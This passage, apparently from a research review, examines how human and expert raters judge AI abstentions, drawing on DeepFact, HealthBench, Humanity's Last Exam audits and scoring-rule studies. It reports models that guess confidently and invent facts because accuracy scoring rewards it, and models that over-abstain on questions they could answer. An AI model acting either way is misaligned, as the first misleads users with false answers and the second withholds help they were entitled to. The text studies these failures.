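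The experts judged 87 of these 143 claims correctly (60.8%). They knew that some claims were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. Someone who called every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, though the experts could not have known that most of the test claims were false.

The total doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms, but it sets bounds on both. If the experts accepted all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 false ones, or 53%. If they wrongly rejected all 23, they caught 73%. The low end is more worrying because, in the small model of the rater with half credit for abstentions and no false alarms, a 53% detection rate makes guessing worthwhile whenever the AI has more than about a 6% chance of being right.

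These were subtle errors in technical reports, where a difficult claim can take hours to check, but a genomics specialist would reject "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" in seconds. The result is a reason for caution when experts judge long, specialised answers in limited time.

### Auditing an AI's objections

Huang and colleagues then used the same experts in a different role. Their procedure, audit-then-score, treats the experts' labels as a first draft:

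1. An AI verifier searches the literature and gives its own verdict on every claim.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits the verdict with its reasons and evidence.
3. An auditor compares these with the reasons for the current label, and changes the label only if the AI's case is stronger.
4. The researchers score the verifier against the revised labels, and a stronger verifier can then challenge those.

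In the main experiment, each expert audited challenges to their own labels. The researchers told them that both they and the AI made mistakes, but not how good each AI was. The last two verifiers were versions of DeepFact-Eval, which Huang and colleagues built to search for relevant papers and then look for specific details in them.

| Round | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on hidden claims |
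|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| Auditing SmolAgents (GPT-4.1) | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| Auditing DeepFact-Eval (GPT-4.1) | 247 | 7.7% | about 86% |
| Auditing DeepFact-Eval (GPT-5) | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

By the fourth round, the experts' labels were right on 130 of the 143 claims. The three audits together took about half as much expert time as the first pass.

### How much of the gain came from the AI?

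Huang and colleagues report how often the experts and an AI were right before and after an audit, and the figures match the first audit. These figures imply that the AI alone was right on 72.7% of the hidden claims. Replacing the experts' labels with the AI's would therefore have raised accuracy by about 12 points. The experts' decisions about when to believe the AI added nearly 8 more.

The experts and the AI disagreed on 63 hidden claims. The AI was right on 40, and the experts switched to its verdict on 32 of those. The experts had been right on the other 23, and they kept their verdict on 19 of those. They did much better than people in the film-question experiments, where an AI's wrong answers led people away from correct ones. Knowing the subject and having already committed to a verdict may both have helped these experts.

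On another 16 claims, the expert and the AI were both wrong, and the audit corrected none of them. The procedure reopens a claim only when the expert and the AI disagree, so a mistake they share goes unnoticed until a better verifier disagrees with them.

The human contribution is harder to estimate in the later rounds, when the verifiers were stronger. When one AI agent audited another, the result was more accurate than the audited agent's own verdicts in every pairing, even when the auditor was the weaker agent. Much of the benefit may therefore come from comparing two separate searches, whether a person or an AI compares them. Huang and colleagues had no group of experts who took a second look without AI help, so some of the gain could also come from reconsidering the question.

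### What more experts would add

A developer could instead ask several experts and take a majority vote. Suppose a claim is either true or false, and each judge is right with probability q, independently of the others. Three judges reach the right majority with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q).

With q = 0.608, this is about 66%. Five judges would reach about 70%, and it would take nearly 40 to match the 90.9% that the experts reached by auditing. This calculation simplifies the DeepFact task, where a claim could also be inconclusive, but it shows how slowly accuracy rises with more judges when each is only somewhat better than chance.

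If all the judges always make the same mistakes, the panel's accuracy stays at 60.8% whatever its size. Voting can even lower accuracy. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on half the claims and 31.6% of the time on the rest, perhaps because a popular review article got those wrong. Their average accuracy is still 60.8%. A panel of five is right 99% of the time on the easier half but only 18% of the time on the other half, so its overall accuracy falls to 59%.

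Experts also influence each other. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues found that annotators from a slightly different speciality often deferred to the main annotator, which raised agreement but did not necessarily improve accuracy. Even two language model specialists' expertise could differ too much if one worked on reinforcement learning and the other on systems that retrieve documents. The researchers concluded that panels were impractical for this task because too few people had the right knowledge.

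For abstentions, the voting rule matters as much as the number of judges. Take raters who each catch 40% of errors and wrongly reject 10% of correct answers, and suppose their mistakes are independent:

| An answer is rejected if | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Answer threshold at half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only rater rejects it | 40% | 10% | none (always answer) |
| At least two of three reject it | 35% | 3% | none (always answer) |
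| At least one of three rejects it | 78% | 27% | 0.55 |

Majority voting makes these raters worse at catching errors, because each rater misses more than half of the errors. Rejecting an answer after a single objection brings the threshold close to 0.5, where it should be, but also rejects over a quarter of the correct answers. It is better to treat an objection as a reason to recheck the evidence, as in audit-then-score.

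### One dissenter with an old paper

The review process for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a well-known AI test, shows why a lone objection is worth considering. The test has 2,500 difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Its reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

The research organisation FutureHouse later audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using human reviewers and AI analysis. It concluded that about 29% had answers that conflicted with published evidence, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's organisers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, with several experts per question and a chance for the question's writer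 to reply. They put the disagreement rate at about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

The organisers argue that the higher figure exaggerates the problem, because in several cases one reviewer knew of confirming evidence that the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper. That is a good reason not to rely on one expert, but also a reason not to rely on a simple vote, since the reviewer who found the paper may be outnumbered. The organisers had an interest in a low figure, and the authors who replied were defending their own questions, so the true error rate could be above or below 18%.

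Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists checked each question and answer, AI models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. They confirmed 668 questions as they stood. For questions that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections and an internal expert chose between or combined them, which produced another 1,143 usable questions. (Many of these repairs concerned wording or the explanation, so this is not a count of wrong answers.)

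The remaining 689 questions, more than a quarter, stayed uncertain. Some lacked an authoritative source, experts disagreed on others, and others needed knowledge that the reviewers didn't have. The researchers kept these questions in a separate set, labelled with the kind of specialist each one needed. A panel required to give a verdict on every question would have hidden this uncertainty by recording only the majority's answer.

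### What physicians agree on

In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of AI responses to health questions, physicians decide whether a response meets a given criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Nearly every item had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of items.

The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. They disagreed least on criteria about hedging (19.2%) and most on whether the response had sought missing context (30.0%). Two graders who each marked 77% of criteria as met at random would disagree about 35% of the time, so the physicians' agreement was better than chance but far from complete.

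The reason for the uncertainty made a larger difference. Other physicians had classified some of the questions by whether they were uncertain and why:

| Kind of uncertainty in the question | Graders disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only uncertainty that medicine cannot resolve | 13.4% |
| Some that more information could resolve | 28.0% |

Physicians graded responses to medically unsettled questions as consistently as responses to clear ones. They were less consistent when a question left out a detail, perhaps because they made different assumptions about it. If one physician imagines a healthy adult and another a pregnant woman, they may disagree about whether the AI should have answered or asked for the detail. But these differences between questions explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depends on the particular response and criterion.

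*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compared two independent groups of physicians and also found substantial but uneven agreement. Many of the difficult responses sounded broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who should not take a drug. A bare abstention gives none of this information, so physicians might well disagree about abstentions too.

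Agreement is also easier to measure than correctness. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agrees with the physicians about as well as they agree with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.709 in the original test and 0.707 in a re-check for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI health summaries. An AI grader could therefore replace another physician at much lower cost, but if the grader and the physicians both follow an outdated guideline, their agreement will make the mistake seem better supported.

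### Giving better raters more weight

When raters differ in skill, a developer can give more weight to the better ones. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate each rater's reliability without an answer key. They train a language model to predict the right label, and assume that a rater with reliability β gives label y with probability

β × P(y) + (1 − β)/K,

where P(y) is the model's own probability for that label and K is the number of possible labels. A rater with β = 1 follows the model's predictions, and one with β = 0 picks at random. Training adjusts the model and the reliabilities together so that the labels the raters actually gave become as probable as possible. Raters whose labels fit no pattern end up with little influence.

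The method did well when some raters were much better than others. In one test, Ghiasvand and colleagues combined the 150 best and 150 worst raters of Wikipedia comments, who had labelled each comment toxic, neutral or healthy. A model trained on majority votes was right 66.6% of the time. Training on every label separately raised this to 70.8%, and weighting the raters raised it to 73.1%. When the raters were about equally good, weighting made almost no difference.

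Two results make the method less promising for abstentions. First, it estimates reliability poorly when there are only two options, as in a comparison between an answer and an abstention. On one two-option task, it estimated the reliability of a rater who was right 90% of the time at only 0.28, although it still ranked the raters correctly. Second, for the larger models, the gains were much smaller when raters' errors followed a fixed pattern than when they were random.

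Every simulated group also included at least one rater who was right 90% of the time. If nearly all raters trust fluent scientific names, their labels will favor fluent answers, and the method could learn that pattern and treat the one genomicist who objects as unreliable. Hidden test claims, like those in DeepFact, are a safer way to find that genomicist because each rater is checked against the facts instead of against the other raters.

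Reliability also depends on the subject. Ghiasvand and colleagues have a version that estimates reliability separately for each rater and task, but someone has to divide the questions into tasks first. The DeepFact pilot suggests that "language models" would be too broad to treat as one task.

### Facts for experts, costs for users

All these methods assume that there is a right answer for raters to find. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that developers use ratings for different purposes, and that each calls for different raters:

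- If ratings are evidence about a fact, the raters should be people who know the subject. Agreement among them is a good sign, and a majority vote can make sense.
- If ratings carry authority, they count because the raters represent the people affected. The raters should then be a random or representative group, and there is no reason to expect them to agree.
- If ratings extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, the raters should decide as the developer would, and the developer can overrule them.

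A verdict on an abstention mixes these purposes. A genomicist's opinion should count for more than a layperson's on whether "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" is false, because that is a matter of evidence. But how much harm a false expansion would do is partly a value judgement, and knowing genomics gives nobody special authority on values. Specialists can still supply relevant facts, such as what happens if someone installs the wrong software.

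Coyne recommends separating the parts of a rating and choosing suitable raters for each. For abstentions, specialists could judge whether the rival answer is true, while a representative group of users, or the developer, could set the penalty for errors, L. Without this separation, adding experts may not resolve a disagreement, because experts who agree on the AI's chance of being right can still differ over L. If five genomics experts split three to two for this reason, the split reflects their views on L rather than on genomics.

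Instructions to raters can also fail to distinguish between the purposes. Coyne notes that OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves unclear whether the raters should apply the company's standards, the public's or their own.

### When the question looks easy

Expertise may also distort how a rater sees an abstention, because an expert may badly overestimate the AI's chance of finding the answer. All three chatbots that Kalai and colleagues asked about PGGB got the name wrong, but a genomicist who uses PGGB every week may think that any competent chatbot should know it, and mark "I don't know" as a failure.

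This could cancel the expert's main advantage, which is catching more wrong answers. Suppose a specialist catches 90% of errors and rejects no correct answers. If the specialist gives abstentions half credit, the AI should answer when it is more than 44% likely to be right. If the specialist gives them only 0.2 credit, the threshold falls to 11%, below the 20% for the earlier rater, who gave half credit and caught just 60% of errors.

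It is unclear how often experts blame an AI for not knowing what they find obvious. Huang and colleagues tested claims rather than abstentions, and neither the HealthBench analysis nor the audits of Humanity's Last Exam measured this. Experts could also be more willing to accept that an AI declined, since they know which questions in their field are deceptively hard. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to submit questions that leading models failed, so they had evidence that the questions were hard for an AI.

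A simple experiment could measure whether familiarity with a subject makes raters harsher. Researchers would tell genomicists and people from other fields what PGGB stands for, show both groups the same abstention, and ask whether the AI was right to decline. Both groups would know the answer, so if the genomicists were harsher, their familiarity with the subject would be the likely cause. To find out which group judged more accurately, the researchers would also need to test whether the AI could have answered.

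### Which abstentions a panel can settle

Experts judge most reliably when the reason to abstain lies in the question itself. They can recognise a false premise, or a medical question that the evidence doesn't yet answer. When a detail is missing, they should first agree on what the user has and hasn't said, since the physicians disagreed most about this.

A panel can also decide between an abstention and a particular wrong answer if someone finds the evidence and the others look at it. For PGGB, one genomicist with a link to the software is enough. If the other AI's answer turns out to be correct, the panel can reasonably prefer it, but that doesn't show that the abstaining AI should have answered.

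Some disputes will remain after everyone has seen the evidence, as they did for the 689 uncertain questions in *HLE-Verified*. For some of those, the best response was probably to say that the question couldn't be answered as written, but that response would have counted as a failure under the original answer key.

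## How can one find out whether the model could have answered?

A genomicist can immediately reject "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", but can't tell what the AI that declined would have answered. To find out, a developer can ask the same model the question again, tell it that it must answer, and grade the result.

### Asking again without the option to decline

Chatbots pick their words partly at random and may answer differently each time, so the developer samples many forced answers and compares the share that are correct with the answer threshold. If the threshold is 0.75 and the model gives the correct answer, "PanGenome Graph Builder", in 3 of 20 forced attempts, it was right to decline, but if it does so in 19 of 20, it should have answered.

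Results near the threshold are much shakier. With a true success rate p and n samples, the standard error of the measured share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.75 and n = 20, the standard error is about 0.10, so the measured share could easily be anything from 0.55 to 0.95. A model with a true rate of 0.65 should decline, but about 12% of the time it will get at least 16 of the 20 right and seem to have been too cautious. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes nearly 470 samples per question.

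Estimating the average success rate takes only one forced answer per question, and 500 declined questions give a standard error of at most about 0.02. But an average can hide mistaken abstentions, as Moon (2026) found in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, which tested twelve versions of small open models. When the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply and stated a threshold of 0.5, OLMo 3 declined nearly all of 500 factual questions. Its forced answers to these were right only 32% of the time, so as a group the abstentions look justified. Across all twelve versions, however, the models answered only 7% of the questions, while a confidence estimate calibrated on known answers selected 46% to answer. The forced answers to those were right 71% of the time, so many of the abstentions were mistakes at that threshold.

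A model can also get a multiple-choice question right by guessing. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic puzzles and added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it about a third of the time. Without that option, they got about 66% of those same puzzles right. Ling and colleagues conclude that the abstentions came from bias rather than inability. But if a model either works out the answer or guesses at random, 66% means that it worked out only about a third of them. An accuracy of 66% is also below a threshold of 0.75 for answering, so whether these abstentions were wrong depends on how bad an error would be.

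Some of the "Unknown" answers may not have been abstentions, either. In a logic puzzle, "Unknown" can mean that the premises don't settle the matter, and it is the correct answer to some puzzles in both collections. When the models were prompted to explain why they chose it, their explanations cited the puzzle rather than their own limitations at least 94.6% of the time.

Without forced answers, one cannot tell caution from over-abstention. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight current models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. When the correct answer was among the options, the models abstained between 0% and 63% of the time, and the researchers counted every such abstention as false. ChatGPT Astra abstained most but was also the most accurate when it answered, so it may have been declining the questions it would have got wrong.

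### The four outcomes

The method goes back to attempts to train models to admit ignorance. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions from Llama-2-7b-chat, which almost never declined of its own accord. They counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. Then they trained the model to answer the known questions and decline the rest, and sorted its responses to new questions into four outcomes:

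| Outcome | What the trained model does | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | Answers correctly | 28.6% |
| Unknown known | Declines a question it knew | 19.2% |
| Known unknown | Declines a question it didn't know | 46.2% |
| Unknown unknown | Answers wrongly | 6.0% |

Cheng and colleagues add the known knowns and the known unknowns to get a "truthful rate", which is about 75% here. A rater would have seen only that the model declined 65% of the questions. The sampling shows that the model knew 45% of the test questions before training and declined more than 40% of those afterward.

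Requiring ten correct answers out of ten is a strict but noisy standard. A question that the model gets right 90% of the time passes 35% of the time, and one it gets right 74% of the time passes about 5% of the time. A stricter standard also raises the truthful rate of abstentions, because it moves questions from known to unknown and so counts more abstentions as truthful. Cheng and colleagues found that the truthful rate rose as they tightened the standard, but some of that gain may come from the definition. Under their strictest standard, a model that declined every question would score 55%.

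### Prudence and over-conservativeness

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, compared a model's responses before and after training it to decline. Take the questions that the old model did not answer correctly. If the new model declines A of these and gets B wrong, then

prudence = A / (A + B).

Now take the R questions that the old model got right. If the new model declines C of them, then

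over-conservativeness = C / R.

The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. A model that never declines scores 50%, and so does one that always declines.

Yang and colleagues tried this on trivia questions with a larger Llama 2 model. When told that it could decline, the model scored 34% on prudence and 12.5% on over-conservativeness. Their best training method raised these to 68% and 16%, for an honesty score of 76%.

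The old model gave only one answer per question, so a lucky guess counts as something it could have answered. The score also contains a hidden answer threshold. Declining a question that the old model got wrong raises prudence by about 1/W, where W is the number it got wrong, and declining one that it got right raises over-conservativeness by 1/R. If the model's other answers stay the same, declining therefore improves the score on average when

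p < R / (R + W),

which is the old model's overall accuracy. That was 74% on the trivia questions and 50% on a second, harder set. If the model had a 60% chance of being right, the score would favour declining on the first set and answering on the second, though nothing about the harm of an error had changed.

### What newer studies measure

Recent work still compares abstentions with the answers the model would have given. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) reports "abstain accuracy", the share of questions on which the model either answered correctly or declined when it would have been wrong. An unnecessary abstention lowers this score by as much as an avoided error raises it, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

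Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, argue that no single score can show which model abstains better if the models answer different numbers of questions. They imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was surest of. They therefore compare methods at the same coverage (the share of questions answered).

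At a given coverage c, suppose the model would have got a share r of all questions wrong, and a share G of the declined questions wrong. If declining leaves its other answers unchanged, the error rate among the answers it gives is

(r − (1 − c)G) / c.

Suppose a model would get 40% of questions wrong if it answered them all (r = 0.4), but it answers only 70% of them (c = 0.7). If it would have gotten 84% of the declined questions wrong (G = 0.84), the error rate among the questions it answers falls from 40% to 21%. If it declined at random, G would be 0.4 and the error rate would stay at 40%.

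Zhang and colleagues measured G, the share of abstentions that replaced an answer that would have been wrong, for three models on three sets of factual questions. When they withheld the answers the model had rated least probable, G averaged 59%. When they instead withheld answers based on semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, G averaged 85%. For a model trained to abstain, G was 84%, so about one in six of its abstentions replaced an answer that would have been right.

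### Reading the model's confidence

Forced answers show what a model would have said, but not why it declined. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first asked GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it assigned to its choice, rescaled to match its accuracy. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second much better than the question's difficulty or subject did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

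To test whether low confidence causes abstention, they changed confidence inside another model, Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between the model's internal numbers on questions where it was confident and on questions where it was not, much as Fein and colleagues had done with hedged and plain answers. Adding this difference cut abstentions to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised them to 66.5%. Accuracy on the answered questions was 53.7% after adding and 59.2% after subtracting. If the answers the model gave after subtracting stayed the same after adding, about half of the additional answers were right.

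A model can base its abstentions on its confidence and still choose poorly which questions to decline. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it declined 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right. If its answers to the rest were the same as when it had to answer, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right, only about nine percentage points less than on the questions it chose to answer. The prompt encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

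Kumaran and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on each question 20 times with the options shuffled. The share of correct answers, which a forced-answer test measures, only weakly predicted whether the model would abstain.

A model's confidence could be more useful to a rater than the abstention itself. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-4o's confidence scored 0.90 at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma's scored only 0.62, and a direct reading of its internal numbers did no better. A developer would have to check how reliable the confidence is for each model before showing it to raters.

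How well a confidence estimate works also depends on the subject. Moon calibrated one on a set of trivia questions and used it, with a threshold of 0.75, to decide which questions to answer in another set. This did worse than declining every question. Zhang and colleagues report that training can also weaken a model's confidence signals, though recalibrating on the trained model largely solved this.

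A different internal signal might show what kind of abstention a rater is seeing. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one detail. For missing knowledge, they paired the question of who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with the question of who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist. Other pairs contrasted clear questions with ambiguous ones, and harmless requests with harmful ones. They used each kind of pair to compute a direction inside a small model, Qwen3-4B, and found that pushing the model along that direction could make it abstain more or less.

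The three directions overlapped, and pushing along one also affected the other kinds of abstention, so they would be an unreliable way to tell a safety refusal from a lack of knowledge. The missing-knowledge direction was also derived from invented things, whereas PGGB is real and a model may half remember it. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that ordinary confidence barely separates questions a model would get wrong from questions that have no answer, so it doesn't solve the problem either.

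### What raters believe the model can do

Raters see neither forced answers nor internal signals, so they must rely on their own impression of what the model can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that raters judge an action by how well they expect the AI to act afterwards. In their example, a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better if the car drives excellently but much worse if it drives clumsily.

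They tested this with videos of a simulated car. One group first watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster and a more cautious way of driving the same route, both legal.

People who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group, from 259 recruits, and used only the choices that participants said they were extremely confident about. So the experiment shows that beliefs about an AI's ability can change ratings, but it gives a poor estimate of how much.

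A rater who overestimates the model's chance of being right will mark down an abstention. For example, a genomicist who assumes that any competent chatbot knows PGGB will mark a model down for declining a question about it.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of what the AI does. For abstentions, the sample could be forced answers to declined questions on the same subject. A developer might tell raters that the model was made to answer 200 such questions about genome software and got 9% right. A rater who has never heard of PGGB could then reasonably approve of the abstention, although the model might have answered this question correctly. The sample has to come from declined questions, because the model's accuracy on the questions it chooses to answer would make it look too capable. The developer also should not pick out the most embarrassing failures,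 which Dandekar and colleagues would call manipulation.

But more accurate beliefs among raters don't guarantee better training. In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained agents to cross a grid with cliffs, using ratings from simulated raters. Raters who knew that half of an agent's moves could go astray produced a better agent than raters who assumed perfect control. When only a tenth of the moves could go astray, the raters who assumed perfect control did better.

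### When a forced answer misleads

The forced-answer test changes the prompt, and small changes to a prompt can have large effects. In Moon's experiments, adding one line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a stated threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A different prompt would therefore have produced a different set of abstentions to test.

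The model's answer can also change. When Kumaran and colleagues added the option to abstain, GPT-4o's original choice remained its top choice among the four real options in only 82% of cases. Pressing a model harder may even make it abstain more often. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), one model's abstention rate rose by 41 percentage points when a user insisted on a claim and asked for confirmation. A developer should therefore try several wordings and check that the results agree.

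The test must also give the model the same tools and time it had when it declined. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes such a test with Qwen3-8B, which answered from documents retrieved for each question. When forced to answer the questions it had declined, the model was right 11% of the time, compared with 54% on the questions it had chosen to answer. It was mostly right to decline given those documents, but a better search might have found the answer.

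Some of a model's knowledge never appears in its answers. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases where a model's internal numbers ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, yet the model failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. That knowledge would not have helped a user, so the model was right to decline. But a developer who learns of it might find a way to train the model to use it.

Finally, grading the samples requires somebody who knows the answer. Without the answer, the developer can only check whether the samples agree with each other, which is what semantic entropy measures. This catches a model that expands PGGB differently each time, but not one that has learned a false expansion and repeats it in all 20 attempts.

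## Can questions with known answers replace the rater's judgement?

For many questions, an answer key makes it easy to grade the samples in a forced-answer test. If the key lists "PanGenome Graph Builder", a rater only has to see that "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" doesn't match it, instead of having to decide whether that answer is true. In the small model of the rater, this brings the error detection rate close to 100% and the false alarm rate close to zero, provided the key is right. With a suitable penalty for errors, the AI then gets the best average score by answering only above the threshold the developer has chosen.

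The grader still has to recognise abstentions and correct answers that are worded differently. Language models usually do this, and seem to do it fairly well. Moon compared two automatic graders with labels assigned by hand to 240 replies. A language model agreed with the labels on 97.1% of the replies, and a simple program that matched text and looked for phrases such as "I don't know" agreed on 83.8%. The program looked for abstentions only in the first sentence, but many came later or were implied.

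### Accuracy scores favour guessing

An answer key doesn't help assess abstention if the scoring treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Nature* that most AI tests work this way, so a guess never scores worse than an abstention. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades responses to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, and a fair response with some invented facts would get a 5 or 6.

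Scoring models on accuracy alone can lead a developer to choose the wrong one. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly, against 16.0% for the more cautious GPT-5-mini, but it also got 76.8% wrong, against 20.8%. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

Kalai and colleagues argue that some questions, such as those about unlisted birthdays, will always be out of reach, however much models learn and however well they search. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model that has only been pretrained will invent some facts even if its training text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain instead, but a developer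 who selects models by accuracy has no incentive to train it that way.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing questions but adding the scoring rule to the prompt. For example, a correct answer might earn 1 point, an error 0 and an abstention 0.75, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. This is equivalent to giving abstentions 0 and deducting 3 points for an error. If an error scores no worse than an abstention, the model is instructed to make its best guess. Either way, the model and the grader use the same value of L, which human raters otherwise have to imagine.

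To see how this would change a developer's choices, they tried a simple method for reducing errors on SimpleQA. A model answered each question twice and judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The table shows average scores without and with this check.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy, no rule stated | Rule stated, errors cost nothing | Rule stated, errors cost 1 point |
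|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's score under ordinary accuracy but raised every score when the prompt stated the scoring rule, even if errors carried no penalty. In the middle column, however, the prompt had ruled out abstaining, so the model picked the better of its two answers. The check also raised all four scores when errors lost a point and the prompt didn't mention the penalty, so the penalty itself accounts for much of the benefit. Stating the rule also lets a model be cautious on one test and guess on another, without losing accuracy for its caution.

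The models were still overconfident. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. With one exception, they did abstain more as the stated threshold rose.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded even less to penalties. They told 11 leading models that a wrong answer carried a penalty of between 1 and 100 points, and gave them questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science. The models typically declined less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that gets 10% wrong loses about 9 points per question on average. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

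Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. A model could learn to follow a stated threshold in an exam and still misjudge how much an error would hurt someone who asks about an elevator's capacity. Their scoring also has no category for hedged answers.

### A high abstention rate can mislead

In November 2026, Moon tested whether small open models follow such rules. The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' wording, and half of them also had a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". These are the average abstention rates of the twelve models on the same 500 questions:

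| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line had a far larger effect than the threshold. With the line in the prompt, the models were just as reluctant to answer at a threshold of 0.5, when they needed only an even chance of being right, as they were at 0.9. A developer who tried only that prompt at 0.9 might mistake this reluctance for suitable caution.

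Abstention had little room to rise where rates were above 90%. But four other models declined between 38% and 66% of the questions, and the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points to their rates. Without the line, abstention had plenty of room to rise but fell as the threshold rose.

Moon also looked at individual questions. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at 0.9, unless the wording has changed its confidence in its answer. Without the "I abstain" line, the models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and one model broke it on 40%.

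The models could have failed because they lacked accurate estimates of how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether they would give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. Most of them evidently had trouble applying the rule even when given the probability, although some gave their own assessment of the answer as much weight as the stated figure.

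Moon therefore recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change consistently with the threshold, and which questions it chooses to answer. The models tested were small, with at most 32 billion parameters in the additional tests, and the leading models in Kalai and colleagues' study responded better. But a rater's approval of a single abstention also leaves doubt about whether the model can tell which questions to decline, because a model that declines nearly everything will also decline the questions it should.

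### Questions that should have no answer

An answer key can also include questions marked as having no answer. *AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues, combines 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Most of the labels come from the people who made the original datasets. For three of the datasets, Kirichenko and colleagues made the unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They also relabelled questions about current events whose answers had changed since the models were trained, and such labels go out of date.

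Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classifies each response as an abstention or not. Its classifications matched human labels on 88% of a sample. If it misclassifies abstentions and other responses at the same rate, a model that abstains on 10% of the questions will appear to abstain on about 20%, and one that abstains on 90% will appear to abstain on about 80%. Differences between models will therefore look smaller than they are.

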